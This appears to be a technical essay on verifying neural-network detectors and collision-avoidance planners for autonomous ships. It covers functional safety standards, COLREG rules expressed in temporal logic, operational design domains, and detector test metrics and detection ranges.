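A layer of a neural network commonly computes

y = max(0, Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of adjustable constants. The max function replaces negative results with zero. For example, a toy detector might have one node and two inputs, an object's contrast with the sea and its apparent size, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If both weights are 1 and the constant is −1, the score is max(0, contrast + size − 1). The program reports an object if the score exceeds 0.5.

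This program decides whether the sum is negative and whether the score exceeds 0.5. A tester runs it on a tanker and a patch of empty sea. The tanker's sum is positive and its score is above 0.5, while the empty sea's sum is negative and its score is not above 0.5. These two inputs run every statement and both outcomes of each decision. Each decision has only one condition, so they also achieve full MC/DC, the measure for SIL 4.

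| Input | Contrast | Size | Score, first version | Score, retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8, reported | 1.8, reported |
| Empty sea | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0, not reported | 0, not reported |
| Kayak | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0, missed | 0.6, reported |

The first version passes both tests with 100 per cent coverage but misses the kayak. Suppose the developer retrains the detector and gets weights of 2 for contrast and 1 for size, and a constant of −0.9. The retrained version reports the kayak. The same two tests give both versions the same coverage because their code is identical and they differ only in their parameters, which the coverage tool does not measure.

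Larger networks make full coverage even easier. A layer with 1,000 nodes repeats the same instructions 1,000 times, and an ordinary photograph will almost certainly make some of the sums positive and others negative, so it covers both outcomes of the max function. This is also true of an untrained network with random weights.

A tester could set a stricter target and require every node to be positive in at least one test and zero in another, but in principle two inputs could meet it. A network of 1,000 nodes has 2^1000 (about 10^301) combinations of positive and zero. Not all of them can occur, but the formula connecting input to output changes from one combination to the next, and no set of tests could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

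Coverage is more informative for hand-written code because programmers usually put a branch where they want to treat two cases differently. If a radar filter contains the instruction "if the echo is small, discard it", a tester who wants full branch coverage has to supply a small echo and will see the filter discard it. ISO and IEC explain that the structure of conventional code corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, and that most data-driven software lacks this property. Even in hand-written code, though, coverage cannot reveal that a necessary branch is missing.

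TR 5469 still considers structural coverage applicable to the software libraries and to the code that describes the network, though less informative than it is for traditional code. Coverage can show, for instance, that the code for handling a missing camera frame has never been run.

### Disciplined process

Engineers cannot measure the failure rate of new software before it goes into service, so IEC 61508 relies heavily on how they developed it. The reasoning is that careful specification, review and testing prevent most mistakes and catch many of the rest.

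The same careful process can produce learned components that work differently. The two speedboat detectors with equal scores, one relying on hull shape and the other on viewpoint, could have identical documentation except for their random starting values. An auditor who examined only the process would have to accept both or reject both.

ISO and IEC nevertheless devote most of their guidance on verification to evidence from development. They regard the alternative, extracting understandable rules from the trained network, as generally harder. A disciplined process can prevent some learned faults. In their example of a labelling policy, two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10 per cent. On the coaster's data, this could reveal that annotators often label boats hauling nets as ordinary motor vessels. It would not show whether a network trained on the corrected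 labels recognises the boats by their nets or by something else in the picture.

### An approved version that stays approved

A frozen network meets the last premise literally, since its parameters do not change, but the traffic around it does. The National Academies say that many of the places where learned systems work are *open worlds*, in which new kinds of object appear even when the system is operating within its intended conditions. They conclude that developers need a continuous cycle of detecting novelties, collecting data on them, retraining the perception system and adapting the control system.

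Hand-written software can also become outdated when traffic changes, but engineers can often limit the repair. They usually analyse the effect of a change, then recheck the modified module and any others it affects. If the coaster's engineers raise the limit in the rudder function, they can show that the change doesn't affect the code that reads the radar. But retraining a detector affects the whole network, and each retrained version needs approval again.

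ISO and IEC suggest that developers define, during development, which events will trigger a change and what they will then do. The two organisations are more wary of networks that keep learning in service, because the networks' behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

### What still works

Most of the software around a neural network is conventional. ISO and IEC consider that engineers can use existing standards to assess libraries, compilers and machine code, as well as the code that implements the network's arithmetic and the code that translates the model and its parameters. They note that TensorRT, a tool that converts trained models into a form that runs in service, is already certified.

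Timing is easier to check because of the same simple structure that makes coverage uninformative. A basic feed-forward network performs the same number of multiplications for every image, so engineers can work out its worst-case running time and confirm that the planner will receive its list of objects in time. Any later step whose running time depends on the number of objects needs to be tested in crowded water.

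Engineers can store an error-detecting code with the parameters so that the computer can detect when a memory fault has altered them. They can estimate random failures of the processor as they would for any other computer. According to BSI, the draft next edition of IEC 61508 allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware whatever algorithm runs on it.

The interfaces also matter. A written definition of the camera's output would let a reviewer catch colour channels in the wrong order, a mistake that otherwise looks like poor training. A test that sends negative rudder commands through the interface would show whether commands to turn to port reach the rudder, but it would not reveal a network that never outputs them.

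Conventional review could also find one of the coaster's most dangerous faults, the hand-written rule that discards small radar echoes unless the camera confirms them. An engineer can read that rule, see the danger and change it. The detector would still miss the kayak, but the planner would receive the radar echo showing that something was there.

### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO and IEC use TR 5469 to sort AI technology by how well engineers can assure it and by what it does in the system. They offer the scheme as an example. It has three technology classes:

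- **Class I** covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards, such as a simple linear formula whose few parameters an engineer can check.
- **Class II** covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- **Class III** covers technology for which no such methods are known.

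The class applies to individual elements of a product, so the library that multiplies matrices can be in Class I while the network that uses it is in Class II or III.

The usage level describes the technology's role. The examples on the right apply the definitions to the coaster.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A planner that steers without waiting for the officer |
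| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1, B2 | Used only in development; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not | A network that helps to tune a hand-written planner |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route optimiser that sends the ship through busier water |
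| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A fuel adviser on a separate computer |

Existing methods are sufficient for Class I at every level. For Class II at levels A to C, engineers have to add requirements suited to the level. For Class III at those levels, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate set of methods when they published the report. At level D, even Class III technology is acceptable because the isolation protects the safety function. The scheme allows learning in service only at level D.

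The boundary between Classes II and III depends on a judgement that is hard to check. A developer who places a detector in Class II claims that suitable methods exist, but someone still has to show that those methods reduce the risk enough for that detector. A surveyor should not accept the classification as evidence that they do.

### The case for extending functional safety, and the reply

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) argue in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* for building on IEC 61508. They are safety consultants, and Groom previously headed the British defence ministry's maritime regulator. They observe that most autonomous vessels so far have relied on case-by-case arguments within narrow operating limits. Such arguments are hard to compare or reuse on another ship. A shared standard would give developers and authorities the same safety levels and sequence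 of work.

They would keep the first half of the IEC 61508 process, in which engineers analyse hazards and set safety targets, and use TR 5469 to adapt the second half, from building the system to operating it. Their approach would produce the evidence about AI for the safety case, the overall argument that a ship is safe, but would not replace that argument. They also argue that broader methods of analysing complex systems can identify hazards but often don't turn them into requirements that engineers can verify.

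*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, concludes that the regulator's safety principles remain strong, but that the guidance for applying them needs interpretation and additional reasoning when a system uses machine learning. An industry with strict safety rules may therefore be able to keep its framework, provided that it develops new kinds of evidence.

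Barker and colleagues consider a collision-avoidance system with a camera network that does not learn in service and has radar as a second source of information. They place it in Class II, and at level A1 if the vessel is fully autonomous. They work through one property, "specifiability", for which the developer specifies the amount and type of data, the labelling rules and the number of annotators. Methods for meeting these specifications include test plans, traceability and independent checks of randomly chosen labels.

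The paper presents its example as quantitative, but the example contains no numbers. One criterion is "amount of data", with no threshold for how much is enough. The paper leaves full details out of scope, which is reasonable, but the missing numbers are the difficult part. A developer could follow every step and still have no basis for claiming that the detector meets SIL 1 rather than SIL 3. IEC 61508 also relies on judgement when it links methods to levels for ordinary code, but that judgement draws on decades of experience with such code.

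The radar in their example provides redundancy only if the system acts on echoes that the camera has not confirmed. The coaster's system does not, so "camera network with radar for redundancy" would also describe a ship on which one learned fault disables both the camera and the radar.

An owner with limited evidence can proceed in stages, an approach called "crawl, walk, run". The vessel starts under close human supervision in a restricted area, and the owner relaxes these limits as evidence accumulates. This reduces the harm from early mistakes. However, an officer who regularly intervenes will prevent many of the encounters that would have exposed a fault, so the owner has to record what the system would have done without the intervention. Even then, the operating time needed to demonstrate a low failure rate can be impractically long.

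ISO and IEC also describe redesigning the system so that the learned component no longer affects the risk directly, in effect moving it to level C. The coaster could have a hand-written function that slows the ship whenever radar detects anything close ahead, regardless of the camera network's output. Engineers could assure that function conventionally and claim a SIL for it. But the function would have to be good enough without the camera network, and if the radar cannot distinguish a kayak from a wave, it would either miss kayaks or slow the ship constantly. Developers use camera networks partly because conventional software performs poorly at this task, which limits how much of the safety argument they can base on conventional software instead.

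Barker and colleagues are therefore persuasive about the ship as a whole but much less so about the network. Using functional safety methods, a developer can identify the hazards, assure the conventional parts and specify what evidence the network needs, but still has to obtain that evidence by testing the trained network.

### The next edition of IEC 61508 and the successor to TR 5469

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in one of its tables of software methods. It makes no recommendation for or against this method at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2 to 4. The entry covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, so it does not ban learned detectors. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that the entry is under review, that mature functional safety standards generally do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

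The third edition will be more specific. According to BSI, the standard applies on its own to Class I technology in the 2025 draft of Part 1, and to Class II in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft gives no equivalent route for Class III. IEC put the software part to a vote between February and May 2025 and registered its final text for formal approval on 1 June 2026, with circulation of the final draft planned for 24 August. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

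ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will have three parts. The first contains requirements for use with the functional safety standards that apply to the product, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The second contains guidance. The third gives examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that it was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. If IEC publishes its new edition first, manufacturers of Class II systems will have to combine it with a specification that is still changing. In the meantime they can use TR 5469, but as a technical report it has no binding requirements, so a surveyor can check compliance only if the manufacturer and the classification society first agree which of its methods to apply.

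## Stating what a ship's learned component must do

A surveyor can verify a trained network only against a written requirement. But developers often choose machine learning for a task because nobody can specify it in full, so testers have no complete standard to check the network against. Porres and colleagues count navigation under the COLREGs among these tasks.

An incomplete specification is still useful. A tester can check the half-mile passing distance mentioned earlier, even though it does not describe a good manoeuvre. Some requirements for the detector follow from those for the planner, since the planner can't avoid a kayak that the detector reports too late.

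### The collision regulations as requirements

Much of a planner's specification already exists as law in the COLREGs, which were written for people. The rules are fairly exact about which ship has which duty, but much less so about how soon to act, how far to turn and how close to pass.

| Rule | What a tester can measure | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2, responsibility | How close the ships came | The ordinary practice of seamen; when immediate danger justifies departing from another rule |
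| 8, action to avoid collision | Time and size of the manoeuvre, passing distance | "Ample time", "readily apparent", "safe distance", good seamanship |
| 13, overtaking | Whether one ship came up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam | When it is finally past and clear |
| 14, head-on | Whether both ships turned to starboard | How nearly opposite their courses have to be |
| 15, crossing | Which ship has the other to starboard, and whether it crossed ahead | Whether the circumstances allowed it to avoid crossing ahead |
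| 16, give-way vessel | Time and size of the manoeuvre | "Early", "substantial", "well clear" |
| 17, stand-on vessel | Changes of course and speed | When the other ship is clearly failing to act |
| 19, restricted visibility | Speed, direction of any turn | Whether visibility is restricted; what speed is safe |

Rules 13 to 17 apply to ships in sight of one another. Rule 19 applies when ships can't see each other in or near fog, and it doesn't require any ship to hold its course. If a planner knows of another ship only from radar, holding its course could therefore be right under Rule 17 or wrong under Rule 19, even when the ships' positions and speeds are the same.

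The MASS Code does not supply the missing numbers. IMO expects decisions to change course or speed to be "timely", which is no easier to test than "ample time". The developer usually has to set the limits, in agreement with a classification society or the Administration.

### What the closest point of approach can settle

The earlier formulas for TCPA and DCPA follow from the distance between the ships after time t, |r + vt|, where r and v are the other ship's relative position and velocity. The square of this distance is smallest when 2(r · v) + 2t|v|² = 0, and solving for t gives the TCPA.

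Suppose the coaster heads north at 12 knots. Another motor vessel, 3 nautical miles east and 3 north of it, heads west at 12 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second:

r = (3, 3)

v = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12)

TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|² = 72 / 288 hours = 15 minutes

DCPA = |r + v × TCPA| = |(3, 3) + 0.25 × (−12, −12)| = 0

The ships will collide in 15 minutes if neither acts. An immediate turn of 30 degrees to starboard changes the coaster's velocity to about (6, 10.4), so v becomes (−18, −10.4) and the DCPA rises to about 1.1 miles. The table compares this with some alternatives, treating each turn as instantaneous.

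| Coaster's action | Time from the turn to closest approach | DCPA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes, counted from the start | 0 | Collision |
| 30 degrees to starboard at once | 11.8 minutes | 1.1 miles | Passes behind the other ship |
| 30 degrees to port at once | 20.5 minutes | 1.1 miles | Passes ahead of the other ship |
| 30 degrees to starboard after 10 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 0.4 miles | Passes behind the other ship |

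The other vessel is 45 degrees off the coaster's starboard bow and there is a risk of collision, so the coaster must give way under Rules 15 and 16. The other vessel must at first hold its course and speed under Rule 17.

As in the earlier head-on example, turning to port and turning to starboard give the same DCPA, so the choice between them comes from Rule 15, which requires the coaster to avoid crossing ahead if it can. The latest acceptable moment to turn depends on what distance counts as safe. A 30-degree turn is enough for half a mile if the coaster makes it at least 6.8 minutes before the predicted collision, but for one mile it has to turn at least 13.7 minutes before, almost as soon as the example begins. The COLREGs do not give either distance, so whoever chooses it also decides, in effect, what "ample time" means.

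The formulas assume constant courses and speeds and treat each ship as a point. A negative TCPA means that the closest approach has passed. If two ships sail side by side at the same speed, v is zero and TCPA is undefined. The specification has to state what the planner does in that case; otherwise a programmer will decide it unintentionally.

### A rule in temporal logic

DCPA and TCPA describe one moment, but many of the rules concern a sequence of events, such as detecting a crossing, then turning, then passing clear. *Temporal logic* is a notation for stating what must be true and when. Krasowski and Althoff used it in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021) to write what they believed was the first temporal-logic version of the COLREGs. They revised the formulas in 2024 and added a rule for last-minute manoeuvres.

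With the revised paper's time limits, the crossing rule for the give-way ship is as follows. Whenever a crossing begins and lasts at least 60 seconds, the ship must turn clearly to starboard within 130 seconds. At some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the start, the two ships must no longer be on a collision course. In symbols, with simplified names:

G( persistent_crossing → ( F[0, 130 s] starboard_turn ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] ¬collision_possible ) )

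G means "at all times" and F means "at least once in the given period". The arrow means "if ..., then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each name stands for a condition that software can calculate from positions, courses and speeds. For example, a crossing requires a possible collision, another ship in the sector to starboard, and a heading that takes that ship towards one's own port side. A clear turn is a turn of at least 20 degrees.

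Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, count a collision as possible only if it is less than 420 seconds away. In the worked example, the crossing rule therefore starts to apply after eight minutes, when the ships are two miles apart. The coaster would comply if it had turned 20 degrees by the time 4 minutes 50 seconds were left, and if the turn also took it off the collision course in time. An officer might not call that ample time, but the formula shows what the developer counts as ample, and a surveyor can object to the number.

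The notation works for both hand-written and learned planners because it refers only to what the ship does. It also separates the requirement from the reward used in training. Krasowski and Althoff trained planners with and without a reward for following the COLREGs and ran them on about 600 simulated encounters. The planners with the reward still averaged 2.24 violations per run, compared with 2.65 for those without it. A third group, which could choose only actions that the formulas allowed, had no violations. This result follows from the group's design, so it does not show that the formulas express the COLREGs correctly.

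A more recent variant, *signal temporal logic*, gives a margin as well as a yes-or-no result. If ships must stay at least half a mile apart and they pass at 1.1 miles, the margin is 0.6 miles. A negative margin means a violation. *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Torben and colleagues used such margins in 2023 to choose which encounters to simulate next. Earlier methods scored encounters from 0 to 1 without defining an acceptable score.

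### How researchers choose the numbers

The COLREGs set few of the thresholds, though Rule 13 does specify an angle. Krasowski and Althoff note that the regulations fix no angle for Rule 14 and that researchers usually allow 5 or 10 degrees on each side. If two ships meet on courses 7 degrees from exactly opposite, a planner set to 10 degrees classifies the encounter as head-on and plans for both ships to turn. A planner set to 5 degrees classifies it as a crossing and may keep its ship on course as the stand-on vessel.

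In their later paper, Krasowski and Althoff tuned the time limits by hand so that a ship could satisfy all the rules. For example, the software has to recognise a crossing early enough that an ordinary avoiding turn does not trigger the emergency rule. They suggest that a proof-checking program could confirm that the chosen values are consistent, but leave this to future work. Consistency would be valuable, but it would not guarantee good seamanship, because consistent limits could still have every ship turn too late.

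Pedersen and colleagues, most of whom work in DNV's research department, use time limits to define what a stand-on vessel must do. In their example, the vessel must hold its course and speed until the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) falls to 7 minutes. It may then manoeuvre, must do so from 5 minutes, and should never let the other ship come within 2 minutes. They say these values depend on the ship and the location.

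A fixed time corresponds to very different distances depending on how the ships approach each other. In the example, one ship travels at 14 knots and the other at 16. Seven minutes before they would meet, they are 3.5 nautical miles apart if they are head-on, but about 430 metres apart if the faster ship is coming up from directly astern. Pedersen and colleagues therefore add minimum distances based on the other ship's size and manoeuvrability.

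The formula for Rule 17 uses the 7-minute and 2-minute limits but not the 5-minute limit, so a stand-on ship that did nothing at 5 minutes would pass if the other ship turned away at 3 minutes. The formula checks that the encounter ended acceptably, without directly checking whether the stand-on ship did its duty.

Combining the two papers' limits could also lead two planners that each pass their own tests to manoeuvre at the same time. In the worked crossing, suppose the coaster follows Krasowski and Althoff's limits and the other ship follows Pedersen and colleagues'. The coaster's duty to turn and the other ship's permission to turn both begin at 7 minutes. The coaster can comply by completing its turn with 4 minutes 50 seconds left, 10 seconds after the other ship has become obliged to act. Neither paper is wrong, because the values were chosen for different purposes and both papers treat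 them as adjustable. But manufacturers who set such limits separately could create this conflict at sea.

### What the formulas leave out

Krasowski and Althoff assume deep water, good visibility, no marked channels and only power-driven vessels, so they cover only Rules 4, 6, 8(d), 11 and 13 to 17. Pedersen and colleagues cover Rule 2 and more of Rule 8, but they do not give formulas for Rule 18, which sets the duties between different types of vessel, or Rule 19, which covers restricted visibility. Neither set of formulas therefore covers the boat hauling its nets or the fog on the coaster's route. Krasowski and Althoff suggest adding a step that selects the applicable rules from the types of the two vessels, but that step would rely on the detector's labels. If the detector mislabelled the fishing boat, the planner could satisfy every formula and still hold its course towards it.

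Turning the rules into tests loses some of the judgement they require. Pedersen and colleagues test Rule 2 by checking that two regions drawn around the ships never overlap. This is a reasonable minimum, but the ordinary practice of seamen includes much more than keeping ships apart. Their test for "readily apparent" is better. It counts only the first of several small turns, so six turns of 5 degrees score as 5 degrees instead of 30. This reflects the purpose of Rule 8, since another officer might not notice any one of the six.

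Which ship must give way can also depend on the history of the encounter. Krasowski and Althoff give the stand-on rule the lowest priority, so a ship starts to give way if the other one changes course and creates a new crossing. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may breach Rule 13(d). Suppose a ferry overtakes the coaster on the coaster's starboard side and then turns left across its bow. A formula that uses only the ships' present positions could classify this as a crossing and make the coaster give way, but Rule 13(d) requires the ferry to keep clear until it is finally past.

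Krasowski and Althoff could not write a complete specification for emergencies. The rule they formalise requires a manoeuvre that minimises the risk of collision, but the COLREGs do not define such a manoeuvre. They programmed three responses, such as steering behind the other ship, but acknowledge they cannot verify that these minimise the risk.

Formulas also need validation, because they can contain ordinary mistakes. In 2021, Krasowski and Althoff explained that a collision counts as possible if it could occur within a set time, but the inequality printed below has the opposite meaning. This is probably a misprint, but a programmer who copied it would build a checker that ignored the nearest ships. Their first crossing rule also required only that the crossing end, which could happen when the other ship moved into a different sector, even if the two were still on a collision course. The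 2024 version fixes this by requiring that a collision no longer be possible.

One way to find such mistakes is to run the formulas on real traffic. Krasowski and Althoff did this with the tracks of more than 1,200 vessels in three US coastal areas. When a track violates a formula, either the officer broke the rule or the formula is wrong, and someone who knows the COLREGs has to decide which.

### Encounters of several ships

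The steering rules assign duties to pairs of ships. With three ships, one may have to turn for the second and hold its course for the third. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that the COLREGs do not clearly specify what to do in such cases and that nobody can verify compliance until regulators extend them. Most research has left these cases out. In the review by Porres and colleagues, 82 per cent of the studies involved only one other ship. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) still uses Krasowski and Althoff's two-ship formulas for the give-way rules, and *Staying on Spec* (2026), which monitors compliance when the other ship's future movement is uncertain, also defines every encounter for two ships.

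Pedersen and colleagues simulate an encounter between three ships. A 150-metre ship heading east meets a second head-on, while a third crosses from the northwest, on the first ship's port side. The first ship should turn to starboard for the second and hold its course for the third. Neither of the other ships reacts. If the first ship turns to starboard, it passes the second correctly but comes close behind the third. If it makes a full circle before turning to starboard, it gains distance from the third but lets the second get nearer.

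If a tester requires compliance with both duties, no course passes the test until the third ship is close enough for Rule 17 to permit a turn. The specification therefore needs to rank the duties. Rule 2 gives some support for putting avoiding immediate danger first, but it does not rank the turn above the circle, and experienced officers might well choose differently.

A specification can allow for such disagreement by setting limits instead of prescribing one manoeuvre. The developer could ask several officers to judge the same encounters, reject the manoeuvres that all of them consider unsafe, and accept those that all consider sound. Each remaining manoeuvre would need a decision, which the developer would record so that the surveyor could examine it. The resulting requirement is less complete than one that specifies a single correct course, but it avoids presenting one officer's preference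 as the law.

### Turning an ODD into testable conditions

Each of these requirements applies only in certain conditions, which the operational design domain (ODD) has to state. IMO calls for an explicit, well-defined ODD for software and expects designers to derive each autonomous function's ODD from a risk assessment. The design documents should cover external conditions such as wind and wave limits, foreseeable malfunctions, the extent of human involvement, and what has to be in place before someone switches the system on.

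A description such as "good visibility and moderate seas" is too vague to test. Each condition needs a quantity, a limit and a way for the ship to measure it. The conditions below are examples for the coaster's detector. The visibility limit is the one used earlier, and the other limits are invented.

| Description | Testable condition | How the ship measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Good visibility | More than 2 nautical miles | Visibility sensor |
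| No strong glare | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon, or at least 30 degrees from the camera's direction | Calculation from time, position and heading |
| Moderate seas | Waves below 2 metres | Wave radar |
| Working camera | A new image at least every 0.2 seconds | Software timer |
| Familiar waters | Position inside a charted area | Satellite navigation |

A tester can then collect images just inside each limit and just inside several limits at once, such as 2.1 miles of visibility with waves of 1.9 metres and a low sun just outside the excluded angle. The detector may work in each of these conditions separately but fail when they occur together. The limits must also allow for measurement error. If the visibility sensor can read 25 per cent too high, the actual visibility may be only 2 miles when the sensor reads 2.5, so the system should treat any reading of 2.5 or less as outside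 the ODD.

Some conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) are hard to check independently of the learned component. Krasowski and Althoff's formulas apply only if the other vessel is power-driven, so a planner built on them needs that condition in its ODD. The ship learns the vessel's type mainly from the detector. If the detector mislabels a fishing boat as a power-driven vessel, the same error makes the planner appear to be inside its ODD.

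A more general objection is that nobody can specify the boundary completely. The table includes only conditions that someone thought of, and it omits smoke from a burning field, a regatta with hundreds of coloured sails, and a new type of inflatable craft. Adding these would help, but there would always be others in what the National Academies call an open world.

A developer might respond by including in the ODD only conditions for which there is test evidence and treating everything else as outside. This rightly puts the burden of proof on including a condition. But the ship can detect that it is outside the ODD only through quantities it measures, so on a clear, calm day the regatta would pass every check in the table.

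Operating inside its operational design domain (ODD) does not by itself make a network safe, but the written limits are still useful. They show a surveyor which conditions the developer tested, and they allow the ship's systems to be set not to use the detector in conditions outside them, such as two-metre waves. For conditions that nobody listed, the ship needs another way to recognise at sea that the detector's input is unfamiliar.

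## Testing learned perception against the conditions at sea

Before a ship relies on a detector, the developer can measure how well it works in the conditions that the ODD lists. The usual test runs the frozen network on labelled pictures and compares its boxes with those that people drew.

### What the scores measure

A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled box enough. Engineers measure the overlap as *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Besides recall, testers calculate *precision*, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct.

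If a test set has 200 vessels and the detector draws 190 boxes, of which 180 are correct, its precision is about 95 per cent and its recall 90 per cent. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting an object usually raises recall but adds false alarms. *Average precision* (AP) combines the results at all confidence levels into one number, the area under a graph of precision against recall, so an AP of 72 does not mean that the detector finds 72 per cent of vessels. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The stricter AP50–95 is the mean AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

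The strict version penalizes small position errors more heavily for distant vessels, because their boxes are smaller. If a box of 10 by 10 pixels is three pixels too far to the left, its IoU is 0.54, and it fails nine of the ten thresholds. A box of 100 by 100 pixels with the same error has an IoU of 0.94 and fails only one. Yet with a lens that spreads 60 degrees over 1,920 pixels, three pixels are a bearing error of about 0.1 degrees, which hardly matters to a navigator.

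A vertical error matters more if the ship estimates distance from the camera alone. With that lens 20 metres above the water, the waterline of a boat two nautical miles away appears about ten pixels below the horizontal. If the Earth's curvature is ignored, an error of up to three pixels either way would put the boat anywhere between 1.5 and 2.9 miles away. The coaster normally gets distances from radar, but it can't do so for a kayak that the radar misses.

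Confidence scores need a separate test. A detector is *well calibrated* if, for example, 90 per cent of the boxes it reports at 0.9 confidence are correct. A detector can also be well calibrated on average but not in particular conditions. Suppose it reports 900 boxes at 0.9 confidence by day, of which 828 are correct, and 100 at night, of which 72 are correct. Overall, 90 per cent of the boxes are correct, but at night only 72 per cent are. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a survey of the field, lists blurred outlines, moving water and partly hidden vessels among the causes of unreliable confidence. Calibration also does not measure how many vessels the detector misses, because it assigns them no confidence score.

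The planner needs tracks rather than single boxes because it calculates DCPA and TCPA from a vessel's movement. Suppose two detectors each find an approaching boat in 50 of 100 frames, a recall of 50 per cent. One finds it in every other frame, and the tracking software can bridge the gaps. The other finds it in the first 50 frames and then loses it as it gets closer. A test of tracking continuity distinguishes them by measuring the longest gap and how often the software starts a new track for the same boat and has to estimate its speed again.

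Besides masking rare classes, as described earlier, average scores treat all labelled vessels as equally important, so a ship at anchor two miles astern counts as much as a kayak dead ahead. In an example evaluation report from Bureau Veritas, the mean IoU has to reach 0.75, and the model passes with 0.77 although the lowest value is 0.69. Whether that is acceptable depends on which vessels had the low values and where they were.

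IMO has not set minimum scores for AP or IoU. Schmid, Portier and Herrmann (2024), in *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, written for the German maritime agency BSH, expected IMO to discuss acceptable thresholds later. They also note that ISO 16273, the existing standard for night-vision equipment on high-speed craft, does not specify machine-learning features. How much warning the ship needs is a better starting point than an AP threshold, though such a threshold would be easy to check.

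### How far away the ship has to detect a vessel

If two vessels approach each other at a combined speed V and the ship needs a warning time T, it has to detect the other vessel at a distance of at least

R = V × T

Two ships approaching head-on, each at 20 knots, close at 40 knots, so they cover one nautical mile in 90 seconds. Ten minutes' warning therefore requires detection at about 6.7 nautical miles.

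| Encounter | Closing speed | Distance for ten minutes' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Two ships head-on at 20 knots each | 40 knots | 6.7 miles |
| Coaster at 12 knots, ship head-on at 20 | 32 knots | 5.3 miles |
| Coaster at 12 knots, kayak approaching at 3 | 15 knots | 2.5 miles |
| Coaster at 12 knots, stationary boat hauling nets | 12 knots | 2.0 miles |

Ten minutes is a reasonable assumption, though the COLREGs set no figure. In the earlier crossing example, the coaster had to turn at least 6.8 minutes before the predicted collision to pass half a mile clear. Ten minutes would therefore leave about three minutes to establish a track, choose a manoeuvre and let the officer check it.

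An ordinary wide-angle camera cannot provide this warning for a fast ship. Through the 60-degree lens, a ship with a 25-metre beam appears about four pixels wide when seen from ahead at 6.7 miles. Many networks then shrink the picture. *WUTDet* tested most of its conventional image networks at 640 by 640 pixels, which would reduce those four pixels to little more than one. One of its detectors had an average precision (AP) of 3.7 on small objects at that resolution and 34.5 at 1,333 by 800 pixels, but the larger pictures cut its speed from 7.9 to 3.0 frames per second.

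A zoom lens gives more detail over a much narrower field. ABB's *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety* describes a test near Helsinki using a camera with a 30-times zoom and a view 2.3 degrees wide at full magnification. The same ship would then be nearly 100 pixels wide, but the camera would need about 157 such views to cover the whole horizon, so it needs radar, AIS or a wider-angle camera to direct it.

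The ship-equipment maker ABB proposes comparing cameras with a human lookout who can detect a target that spans at least two arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) in its smaller dimension. That lookout could detect a boat two metres high at 1.9 miles and a kayaker one metre high at 0.9 miles. The coaster would then have 3.7 minutes to avoid the kayaker instead of ten. That may be enough, because the coaster can pass closer to a kayak than to a tanker, but the developer has to show that it is, given the coaster's actual turning ability.

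Published figures for real equipment are hard to compare with these requirements. Schmid and colleagues found no independent comparison of the devices on the market, although BSH's survey covered 26 camera systems, 15 of them with built-in AI detection.

| Sensor and evidence | Distance | Time at a closing speed of 40 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, usual working limit | 100–200 metres | 5–10 seconds |
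| Camera system, two vessels shown by day in BSH's trial | More than 1,000 metres | More than 49 seconds |
| Small pleasure craft, expected detection distance | About 5.8 km (3.1 miles) | 4.7 minutes |

The lidar figure comes from *NavEYE* (2026), which describes a multi-sensor system and takes the limit from work on cars. The camera observation comes from BSH's field trial in the German Bight. Schmid and colleagues used this single observation to illustrate how the system gives the crew an overview, and it does not show the maximum range. The figure for pleasure craft, from Maritime Reporter (2021), is a calculated estimate in a comparison of human lookouts with zoom cameras.

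Combining sensors should help, but most published results cover short distances or do not report distance. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) simulated several uncrewed boats sharing lidar measurements, which raised AP50 from about 51 to 80 at 150 to 200 metres. This gain came from viewing a vessel from several boats, which a single coaster cannot do. *NavEYE* reports that few studies combine cameras, AIS and radar, and that automotive radar differs too much from marine radar for results to transfer easily.

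For large ships, the ten-minute warning therefore has to come mainly from marine radar and AIS. The camera is more useful for detecting small craft that these miss and for identifying vessel types. A trial by the British classification society Lloyd's Register supports this division. Assessors compared the camera system with radar, AIS and the crew's lookout over five days and 828 miles on a container ship in the Mediterranean. According to SWZ Maritime's *LR assesses AI navigation tech in live trial* (2026), the camera system detected nearby targets with weak signatures that were not always visible on the traditional systems.

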